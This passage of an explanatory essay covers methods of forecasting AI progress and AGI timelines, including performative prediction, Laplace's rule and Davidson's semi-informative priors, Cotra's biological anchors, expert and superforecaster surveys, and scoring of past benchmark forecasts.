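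Jonas and colleagues are developing such a tool for AI policy. They want users to be able to vary the assumptions and work backwards from an outcome, for example by searching for conditions under which an AI takeover becomes more than 90% likely. As evidence that this can work, they cite a 2005 accident in the online game World of Warcraft, when a programming error let a disease spread among players. Standard epidemic equations assume that a population mixes evenly, but the players did not. They also cite a Stanford experiment in which 25 characters run by language models developed unscripted social behaviour.

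The game showed that real people do things simple equations omit, and the experiment showed that artificial characters can behave plausibly, but neither tested a forecast. The essay also includes a table of sample results in which employment rises by 5% in an equal society and falls by 15% in an unequal one, but it says these cases do not come from real simulations.

Agent-based models have some forecasting record in economics. In 2023, Sebastian Poledna and colleagues reported that a detailed model of the Austrian economy forecast variables such as GDP about as well as standard statistical models. They had national accounts that described households and firms in each industry. Nobody has comparable data on how AI companies make decisions, and many different rules could reproduce the same short history. Ten uncertain choices with two options each give 1,024 versions of a model. For now, agent-based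 models of AI progress are better suited to finding which responses matter than to predicting when events will happen.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Storms do not react to weather forecasts, but investors and governments do react to forecasts of AI. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a public forecast can be right when people respond to it. Let p be the published probability of an event and f(p) the probability that results once people have reacted. The forecast is correct if

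f(p) = p

Such a p always exists if f has no jumps. At p = 0 the resulting probability can't be lower than the forecast, and at p = 1 it can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some p from 0 to 1.

Consider a hypothetical warning about a dangerous AI capability. The capability has an 80% chance of arriving within two years if developers carry on, and a 10% chance if governments impose a pause. Suppose the chance of a pause equals the published probability. Then

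f(p) = 0.8 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × p = 0.8 − 0.7p

A forecaster who ignores the reaction to the forecast publishes 80%, which makes a pause likely and lowers the true probability to 24%. If the forecaster then publishes 24%, the pressure for a pause fades and the probability rises to 63%. Further corrections give 36%, then 55%, and eventually settle at 47%, the only forecast that stays correct after people react to it.

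Repeatedly correcting a forecast doesn't always make it settle. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) gives a sufficient condition for settling, which is that any change in the forecast changes the outcome's probability by a smaller amount. The example here meets that condition, because changing the forecast by one percentage point changes the probability by 0.7 points. With a stronger reaction, the corrections could swing further each time.

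If the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no single correct forecast. Suppose governments impose a pause whenever the published probability is at least 50%, and that the true probability is 10% with a pause and 80% without one. Any forecast of 50% or more is then too high, and any lower forecast is too low. The forecaster can still be right by publishing both conditional probabilities.

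### Stable forecasts and accurate forecasts

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in systems that make many predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default, charges a high interest rate and so makes default more likely. The paper calls a predictive model performatively stable if it has the smallest possible error on the data that result from using it, so that retraining it on those data would change nothing. A performatively optimal model has the smallest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use produces, and it need not be stable.

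Their example of a biased coin shows the difference. In a version with numbers added, the coin lands heads 70% of the time when no forecast affects it. The chance of heads rises by two percentage points for every ten percentage points that a forecast of heads is above 50%.

| Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (ignores its own effect) | 74% | 0.194 |
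| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% (optimal) | 77% | 0.183 |

Only the stable forecast matches the actual chance. But the exaggerated forecast of 83% scores better, because it pushes the coin towards heads and makes the result easier to predict. Forecasters who care only about their accuracy scores could therefore have a reason to exaggerate when their forecasts influence events.

Retraining reaches the stable forecast here after a few rounds. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, states the general condition:

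ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, which measures how bad the model's errors are, and β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. If ε is too large, repeated retraining may never settle on a stable model.

Stability is not always desirable either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the one with the largest error. For example, suppose a coin is fair when the forecast for heads is 50%, and its chance of heads rises or falls by eight percentage points for every ten-point change in the forecast. Retraining leads to a forecast of 50%, which is correct but has the highest possible average squared error, 0.25. A forecast of 100% would produce heads 90% of the time and an error of only 0.1.

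Banks and websites can learn how people respond to their predictions because they make thousands of similar ones. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that this response stays the same over time. The first arrival of AGI can happen only once, so forecasters have to estimate how people will respond to a forecast of it from how people have reacted to other forecasts.

### Investment, warnings and pauses

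Moore's law is the best-known technology forecast that helped fulfil itself. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore's view that it became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip companies believed they would fall behind if they did not keep to the curve. The American semiconductor industry also used it as the baseline for its shared plans.

AI forecasts may similarly affect their own outcome by attracting money and talent. Suppose AGI by some date has a 20% chance if nobody forecasts it, and each percentage point in a prominent forecast adds half a point through investment. Then f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, and the stable forecast is 40%, half of which comes from the forecast itself. If investors respond only to forecasts above some level, there can be two stable forecasts. Say AGI has a 10% chance without a surge of investment and a 70% chance with one, and a forecast of 40% or more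 triggers the surge. A forecast of either 10% or 70% would then be right if investors believed it.

Warnings can attract investment too. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to build it first. A warning that such AI is close may strengthen that belief. Warnings also influence governments. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by many leading researchers, that AI could cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General proposed steps towards global governance of AI and presented them as a response to the statement.

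In 2026, forecasts of very fast progress came amid public calls to slow AI development. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 explicitly excludes a deliberate and substantial slowdown. If such a slowdown happened and 2027 passed without a superhuman AI researcher, the missed date would not show whether the warning had worked or the forecast had been too early anyway. To tell which, forecasters would need to record in advance what they expected under a slowdown and how they would recognise one.

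Estimating the effect of a pause is difficult because of a problem now known as the Lucas critique. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticized economists for using past relationships, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, to predict the effects of new policies. He argued that those relationships depended on what people expected under the old policies, so a new policy could change them.

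The same objection applies to Ho and colleagues' estimate of how fast better algorithms alone would raise capability if compute stopped growing. They measured the contribution of algorithms while compute was growing quickly. If compute were limited, researchers would have more reason to look for efficient algorithms but fewer chips for experiments, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

Nobody has measured how strongly AI forecasts affect investment or policy. Comparing investment before and after a prominent forecast wouldn't isolate the forecast's effect, because forecasters tend to publish bold claims just after visible advances that would attract money anyway. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so agreement between them may partly reflect shared beliefs. Forecasts should at least have less effect over short periods, because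 companies need many months to turn new money into working data centres. A forecast published today can do little to change how much compute they have next quarter. Governments can act faster, since an order to stop a training run could take effect within days.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that reliable forecasts are especially hard when AI improves itself. It predicts that this difficulty will increase demand for forecasting, and that measuring and modelling AI progress will become a large research field with continuous work at companies and public institutions. More frequent forecasts would give researchers more chances to observe how people respond to them, but all of those observations would predate AGI.

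## Estimating events that have no precedent

AGI has never been built, so forecasters can't estimate its probability from past successes. But decades of failed attempts are evidence about the chance of success next year, and an old formula converts the number of failures into a probability.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning applies to something that has failed every time. Suppose each year of research has the same unknown chance, p, of producing AGI, and that at the outset every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of p gives

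∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

The chance of n + m failures in a row is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by the first result gives the chance that m more failures follow the first n:

P(m more failures) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

For long records, this is almost the same as the rule that predicts a trend's remaining life from its age. The chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2).

Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 they had failed to build AGI for 64 years. Under the rule, the chance of 16 more years of failure is 65/81, or 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

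The answer depends heavily on when the count starts. It is 7% if the count starts in 1800, around the Industrial Revolution, and 43% if it starts in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. In 1956, the rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. By 2020, switching between months and years makes little difference, but counting work instead of time still matters. If each year of one researcher's work is a trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises to 71%. That figure implies that researchers will do about two and a half times as much work from 2020 to 2036 as in all the years before.

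Davidson traces the most serious problem to the starting assumption that every value of p is equally likely. This gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, but few ambitious research projects succeed in their first year.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's remedy is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, 1/N. The forecaster also chooses the starting date, the unit of trial and a number v, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

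1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson prefers values of v from 0.5 to 1. With v = 1, the chance of success within the next m trials is

m/(N + n + m − 1)

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI had a 1 in 300 chance of being achieved in the first year, which implies an even chance of success within 299 years. After 64 years without success, the yearly chance is 1/364, and the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. The failures lower the yearly chance by less than a fifth because this forecaster expected them. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures lower it from 1/2 to 1/66.

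Davidson's estimate rises if a trial is a 1% increase in a research input instead of a year, because AI's inputs have grown quickly. His central estimate for 2036 is 4% when he counts years, 8% when he counts growth in total research work and 15% when he counts growth in the compute used for the largest training run. He combined these into an overall estimate of 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

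A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the model, objects that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial". Davidson accepts that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, but argues that the inputs matter more than this assumption. As a check, he modelled AGI as several independent achievements, all necessary, and kept the chance of success in the first century the same. The 4.2% estimate rose to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with 100.

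More importantly, the model ignores how close researchers are to succeeding. Another six years without AGI would lower its estimate of the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370, whether AI had stagnated or had learned to do most of a researcher's job.

### Disputes over reference classes

Davidson chose N by looking at reference classes, which are sets of past cases that resemble AGI. The table shows the results of his formula for several of them.

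| Reference class | First-year chance | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology a research field is trying to build, cautious estimate | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| The same class, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6.4% |
| Developments that transform work and society | at most 1/130 | at most 7.7% |

Even within one class, the rate depends on how the forecaster spreads the chance across years. Suppose AGI belongs with transitions to much faster economic growth, and the only earlier ones were the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Two transitions in about 10,000 years give a 0.3% chance for any 16-year period. Davidson instead assumes that the chance of a transformative development in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This assumption makes such events much more likely in modern times and leads to his limit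 of 1/130.

Sceptics may prefer to group an AGI forecast with earlier forecasts that failed. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec projected human-level AI for about 2010. In 1993, the writer Vernor Vinge expected humans to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. CeSIA describes "Platt's law", the observation that forecasters always seem to put AGI about 30 years away. If ten such dates had passed without AGI, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

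A reference class of past predictions of an unprecedented technology can't contain a success, because the first success would end the series. Predictions of powered flight had the same record until 1903. A fairer class would include forecasts of many technologies, some of which arrived.

The choice of reference class therefore depends on what the forecaster thinks determines when AGI arrives. Someone who thinks sustained research effort matters most will compare AGI with other research goals, while someone who thinks AGI's economic impact makes it harder to achieve will compare it with the Industrial Revolution. Davidson weights the classes by judgement and gives the least weight to mathematical conjectures. Their data are the best, but he doubts that proving a theorem resembles building AGI.

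Forecasters can at least check a rate by applying it to other cases. Suppose researchers are trying to build ten transformative technologies, and a method gives each a 5% chance per decade. The method predicts one success every 20 years on average. If that seems too frequent, 5% is too high. Davidson used a check like this to argue for a first-year chance below 1/100.

### Jumps in 38 technological trends

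Base rates can also help estimate how often a technology leaps far ahead of its previous trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, examined 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs.

AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600, had been rising by two units a year, and reached 800 five years later. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, so it came 95 years early. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years as substantial and those of at least 100 years as large. It called a jump robust if the researchers judged that it clearly departed from a well-defined trend.

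Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one substantial jump, and 15 had a large one. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. Four of them appear below.

| Event | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
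| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 years |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains how steady progress can produce such a jump. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. When they reached that range in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best ships. AI could produce similar jumps in the workplace, because automating the last few tasks in a job has a much larger effect than automating the first few.

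Grace puts the average frequency of large, robust jumps at about 0.1% per trend per year. Ordinary trends probably have fewer, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Neither of its two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a substantial jump, although the image-recognition trend had only two years of data before the AlexNet system of 2012. Jumps may also be a sign of faster progress to come. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump.

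The ten-year threshold is very demanding for AI. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by about 400,000. A sudden 13-fold increase would equal only two years of progress, so AI Impacts would not count it, even though it could take an assistant from three-hour tasks to a week's work.

### Biological anchors

Forecasters can also estimate how much of some physical resource AGI requires and when developers will have that much. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra did this for computation in a report for Open Philanthropy, using the human brain as proof that a finite amount is enough for general intelligence.

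The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, by one estimate that Davidson uses. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by age 30. Cotra called this kind of estimate the lifetime anchor. Her evolution anchor was the total computation in animals' nervous systems over all of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. For four other anchors, she used the brain or the genome to estimate the size of the AI system that developers would have to train.

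Cotra then forecast when developers could afford each amount of compute. According to CeSIA's summary, she assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She weighted the anchors by plausibility and arrived at a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

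In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) rejected this approach. He argued that a machine need not use computation as a brain does, so the brain's total is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. He added that new methods could sharply reduce the computation required, and that nobody can predict when researchers will find them. He accepted that AGI would come eventually, but thought people can almost never predict the date of a new technology until it is about two years away. Moravec's forecast of 2010 had also been based on biology.

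Cotra's range of anchors supports part of this objection. The highest anchor is 10¹⁷ times the lowest, so the forecast depends greatly on the weight given to each. Her defenders reply that the method was meant to give a rough upper bound on the date, since better AI methods could only make it earlier.

Later evidence showed that Cotra had underestimated algorithmic progress, one of the measurable inputs. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, which found that Cotra's forecasts of spending and of compute per dollar were close, but algorithmic efficiency grew by about 200% a year instead of the predicted 30%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

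A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. It starts from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and applies the growth in spending and fall in prices that Cotra assumes, without her limits on either. The middle target is hypothetical.

| Operations required | Wait if algorithms improve 30% a year | Wait if they improve 200% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (lifetime anchor) | 1.4 years | 0.7 years |
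| 10³³ | 25 years | 13 years |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution anchor) | 46 years | 23 years |

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calls Cotra's premises impressively correct and the conclusion 20 years too late. AGI has not arrived, so the 20 years is measured against current expectations. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much compute AGI needs, and that Cotra got this badly wrong. Nobody can measure the true requirement yet, but the largest training runs passed 10²⁴ operations, roughly a human lifetime's worth of computation, in about 2023 without producing AGI, so that amount was not enough with the algorithms of the time.

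### Tasks AI cannot yet do

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) defends reasoning from the brain for tasks that AI can't do at all. For these, he recommends starting from first principles, such as how much computation and data the task should require. He thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some extent.

Erdil's main evidence is how badly people have predicted AI's future from its current abilities. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do. It didn't mention programming, mathematics or image generation, which were among AI's most prominent abilities by 2025. Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu repeated the mistake in 2024. Acemoglu estimated that language models could affect 20% of tasks, that automation would be profitable for 23% of those, and that it would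 cut their cost by about 15%. Multiplying these figures gives an economic gain of 0.7% over ten years. Erdil finds this reasonable for a better version of existing language models, but the estimate leaves out every task that AI might learn to do during those ten years.

Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which shows how much computing power and data are enough when the learning algorithm is good. Developers already have about as much computing power as a brain and, for most tasks, as much data as a person sees, but they lack an equally good algorithm. Evolution took fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations to find one, and AI developers had used somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total by 2025. Erdil assumes that the number of operations needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to fall within any tenfold step between what developers have used and 10⁴⁵. If developers' total grows a thousandfold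 from 10³⁰ by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 tenfold steps from 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁵, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong.

Like Davidson, Erdil spreads probability over an unknown amount of effort, but he adds an upper limit taken from physics. Lowering that limit from 10⁴⁵ operations to Cotra's evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ raises the probability from 20% to 27%. With the limit at 10⁴⁵, the probability would be 16% if developers had used only 10²⁶ operations so far.

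ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, offers a test of his distinction. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best score of 0.5% for the leading models around its release in March 2026. ARC Prize later measured scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. A forecaster had no trend to extend in March, but by July could draw a line through the first two scores. A straight line gave a September forecast of about 40%, while a line on a log-odds scale, which allows for slower gains near 0% and 100%, gave 60% to 66%.

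The scores fit Erdil's claim that extrapolation starts to work once AI can partly do a task, though this is one case with three scores, and nobody had to commit to a scale in advance. They are weaker evidence for forecasting from first principles. The brain shows that the puzzles are solvable, but a forecaster could not have predicted 62.7% within six months from that fact.

Other features of such tests make jumps look more surprising than they should. Designers choose tasks that current models fail, which partly explains low first scores. Developers then have a clear target, and Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. Scores also depend on the software around the model. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context.

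### Probability for the unlisted

Any list of ways that AGI might arrive, or fail to arrive, will be incomplete, so forecasters need to set some probability aside. Davidson initially gives 10% to AGI being impossible, and Erdil halves his result. Both adjustments only lower the chance of AGI, but a model could also be wrong because AGI is easier than it assumes. A more balanced forecast is

P = (1 − w) × P(model) + w × P(other)

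Here w is the chance that the model is badly wrong, and P(other) is the chance of AGI if it is. Erdil's halving amounts to setting w at 50% and P(other) at zero. With a model estimate of 4.2%, a w of 20% and a P(other) of 30%, the combined estimate is 9.4%. Almost two-thirds of that comes from w × P(other), so those two values need as much justification as the model.

A forecaster can adjust the reserve according to how well the model has predicted, as Davidson does with his weights. Even a small reserve can then grow to hold most of the probability if the listed models predict badly. Suppose someone in 1956 gave 90% to Laplace's rule and 10% to AGI being impossible. The rule gave only a 1 in 65 chance of 64 years without AGI, so by the end of 2020 the 10% would have grown to 88%. With Davidson's starting chance of 1 in 300, those 64 years were 82% likely, and the 10% would have grown only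 to 12%.

Past surprises can help set its initial size. In 1953, I.J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before:

P(new kind) ≈ (kinds seen exactly once)/(total observations)

We can see why by removing one observation at random. If its kind was seen only once, that kind no longer appears among the rest.

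Suppose a forecaster has recorded 20 large errors. New training methods caused eight, unexpected spending caused four, changes to tests caused three, and the other five each had a cause that appears only once. The chance that the next large error will have an unlisted cause is then about 5/20, or 25%. If large errors occur in 40% of years, the forecaster should put the chance of one from an unlisted cause at about 10% a year. The estimate depends on how finely the forecaster sorts the causes, because narrower categories are more likely to contain only one error.

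## Human judgement and the combining of forecasts

Even forecasts that come from a formula depend on judgement, because someone has to choose the reference class and decide how much probability to reserve for surprises. Forecasters can also skip the formula and ask people for a probability directly. People can use evidence that no formula includes, such as a planned law or early experience with a new model. They also make errors of their own, some of which can now be measured because enough questions about AI have resolved.

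### From many answers to one forecast

An expert survey collects one set of answers from many specialists. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those it invited. Some gave the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and others gave the probability that it would happen by fixed dates. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Its "median date" is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%.

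Superforecasters are generalists with a record of predicting world events accurately. Most of them qualified through a geopolitical forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency funded in the early 2010s. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that their accuracy lasted for several years. The paper describes LEAP, a standing panel through which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. Panelists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their answers in writing. FRI can ask the same people the same question again, so it can distinguish changes of opinion from changes in who answered.

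Prediction platforms collect forecasts continuously. On Metaculus, users post and revise probabilities, which the site combines into one forecast. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. Prices are a poorer guide to distant events. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract with a 50% chance of paying $1 in 2040 is worth only about 29 cents in 2026 (0.5/1.04¹⁴).

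### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Someone can achieve this by giving every event the average rate, so researchers also want to know how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score measures both. It is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Suppose that 14 of 20 events happen.

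| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for all 20 | Yes | 0.21 |
| 90% for all 20 | No | 0.25 |
| 90% for ten events, of which nine happen, and 50% for ten, of which five happen | Yes | 0.17 |

Separating skill from luck takes many questions. If events have a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 60% scores 0.01 worse on average than a forecast of 70%, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. A researcher would need about 340 independent questions for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. Contests about AI have resolved far fewer, and their questions are not all independent, because the release of one strong model can settle several at once.

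Rethink Priorities scored AI researchers' milestone predictions from a 2016 survey and found a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than always answering 50%. The score depends on judgement, since it was 0.19 before the verdicts on two milestones changed. Prediction markets have a better record on general questions. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved contracts in 12 fields and found that events happened about as often as prices implied. But EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports consistent errors in some highly consequential areas, so good calibration overall doesn't guarantee good calibration on AI.

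### Benchmark forecasts since 2021

In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a forecasting company. Its forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to rise from 7% to about 13% in a year and to 52% by 2025, but the score reached 50% in the first year. They expected 57% on MMLU, and the result was 68%. Both results fell outside their 90% intervals. One participant, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, blamed Hypermind's software for limiting how wide a forecast could be, but thought only the MMLU miss might have been avoidable. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt found Hypermind's next MMLU forecast again far too low, but its MATH forecast good.

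FRI ran a larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions over four months, with incentives for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. For four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

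Later forecasts have been more accurate on some benchmarks. The first three rows of the table come from a survey of forecasts for 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored. The last two rows show the median expert forecast from the LEAP panel.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer), 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
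| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks), 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (programming), 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |

The programming test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while four earlier models had solved three between them. The median expert had expected that score, 33%, at the end of 2030, which looks like a serious miss, but with so few problems the score has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

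*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) includes forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year, and the median member of the public expected three. The superforecasters' median implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to the pace of METR's full record. If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days, as it has since 2023, it would reach 5.8 hours by the end of the year.

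On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. Naam's copy of METR's chart shows four hours, which is already above all three medians. Many panelists may have extended a trend with an outdated slope, or expected the faster pace to end.

### Wording and respondents

AI Impacts' survey shows how strongly answers can depend on wording. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for full automation of labour, meaning every occupation. AI Impacts told both groups of respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so the gap should not reflect economic deployment, which Sarma and colleagues give as one reason for it. Machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how people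 responded to the wording. The answers were also unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that, since the previous survey, the median had moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations.

A headline date can also leave out a condition. The median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Together, these figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. LEAP's definition is also demanding: AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

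*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the slowest of LEAP's three scenarios for 2030 already describes something close to AGI, so panelists who expected slower progress had no option that fit their view. FRI also asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match, so a forecast that 25% will choose "rapid progress" doesn't mean that rapid progress has a 25% chance.

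The choice of forecasters affects the result even among people with good records. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Nuño Sempere writes that his forecasting group, Samotsvety, expects more transformative change from AI than the forecasters FRI selected for its tournament.

### Errors on compute, publications and the economy

Adjusting forecasts towards faster progress may improve them for benchmarks, but not for other measures. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing performance and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as technology companies' share of the stock market, though chance could explain that error. When Prieto pooled all the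 questions, the errors cancelled out and the forecasts appeared unbiased.

The existential risk tournament had a similar split between fields. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by factors of 32 and 60. Building equipment and selling it at a profit involves obstacles that raising a benchmark score doesn't.

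Prieto's questions, however, are weak evidence about AI's effects on the world. Some were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and most resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT. A forecaster can reasonably raise a benchmark prediction because of this record, but it doesn't justify the same adjustment to a forecast of jobs or productivity.

### Short-range skill and long-range questions

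Sempere gives several reasons to doubt that people who predict well over six months will also be the best at forecasting 2040. They learn from frequent feedback, which long-range questions can't provide. They may also have learned to assume that things change more slowly than expected, which usually works over months but can fail badly over decades.

His example of a yearly 2% risk of catastrophe shows how a good record can mislead. There is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that 20 years pass without the event, and someone who always said 0% will then have a better score than someone who always said 2%. Even if the catastrophe happens once in 50 years, the Brier score barely separates them, because their squared errors add up to 1.00 and 0.98 respectively. A logarithmic score, which rewards the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, gives a 0% forecast an infinite penalty if the event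 happens.

Important terms are also vague. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five working definitions of human-level AGI. Some questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, resolve too late for anyone to use the answer. Rewards can distort forecasts on other questions. For example, a prize for correctly predicting unimaginable wealth would be worth little in a world that had it. Forecasters often work unpaid on many questions at once, so they spend little time on each.

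The evidence on whether forecasting skill transfers to longer horizons is mixed. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters separated events from non-events 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters did at 60 days. Prieto found no loss of accuracy between questions of under a year and those of about two years. Over longer periods, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Sempere also cites a later study of slow-moving political variables in which experts had a Brier score of 0.07 at 25 years. That score could be easy to achieve if the events were rare, since giving every event an 8% chance scores 0.07 when 8% of them happen.

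In FRI's tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risk, so choosing the most accurate forecasters would not settle the long-range dispute. Short-range skill may still transfer to long-range questions, but we can't tell yet because nobody knows who is right about 2100.

### Indicators, conditions and revisions

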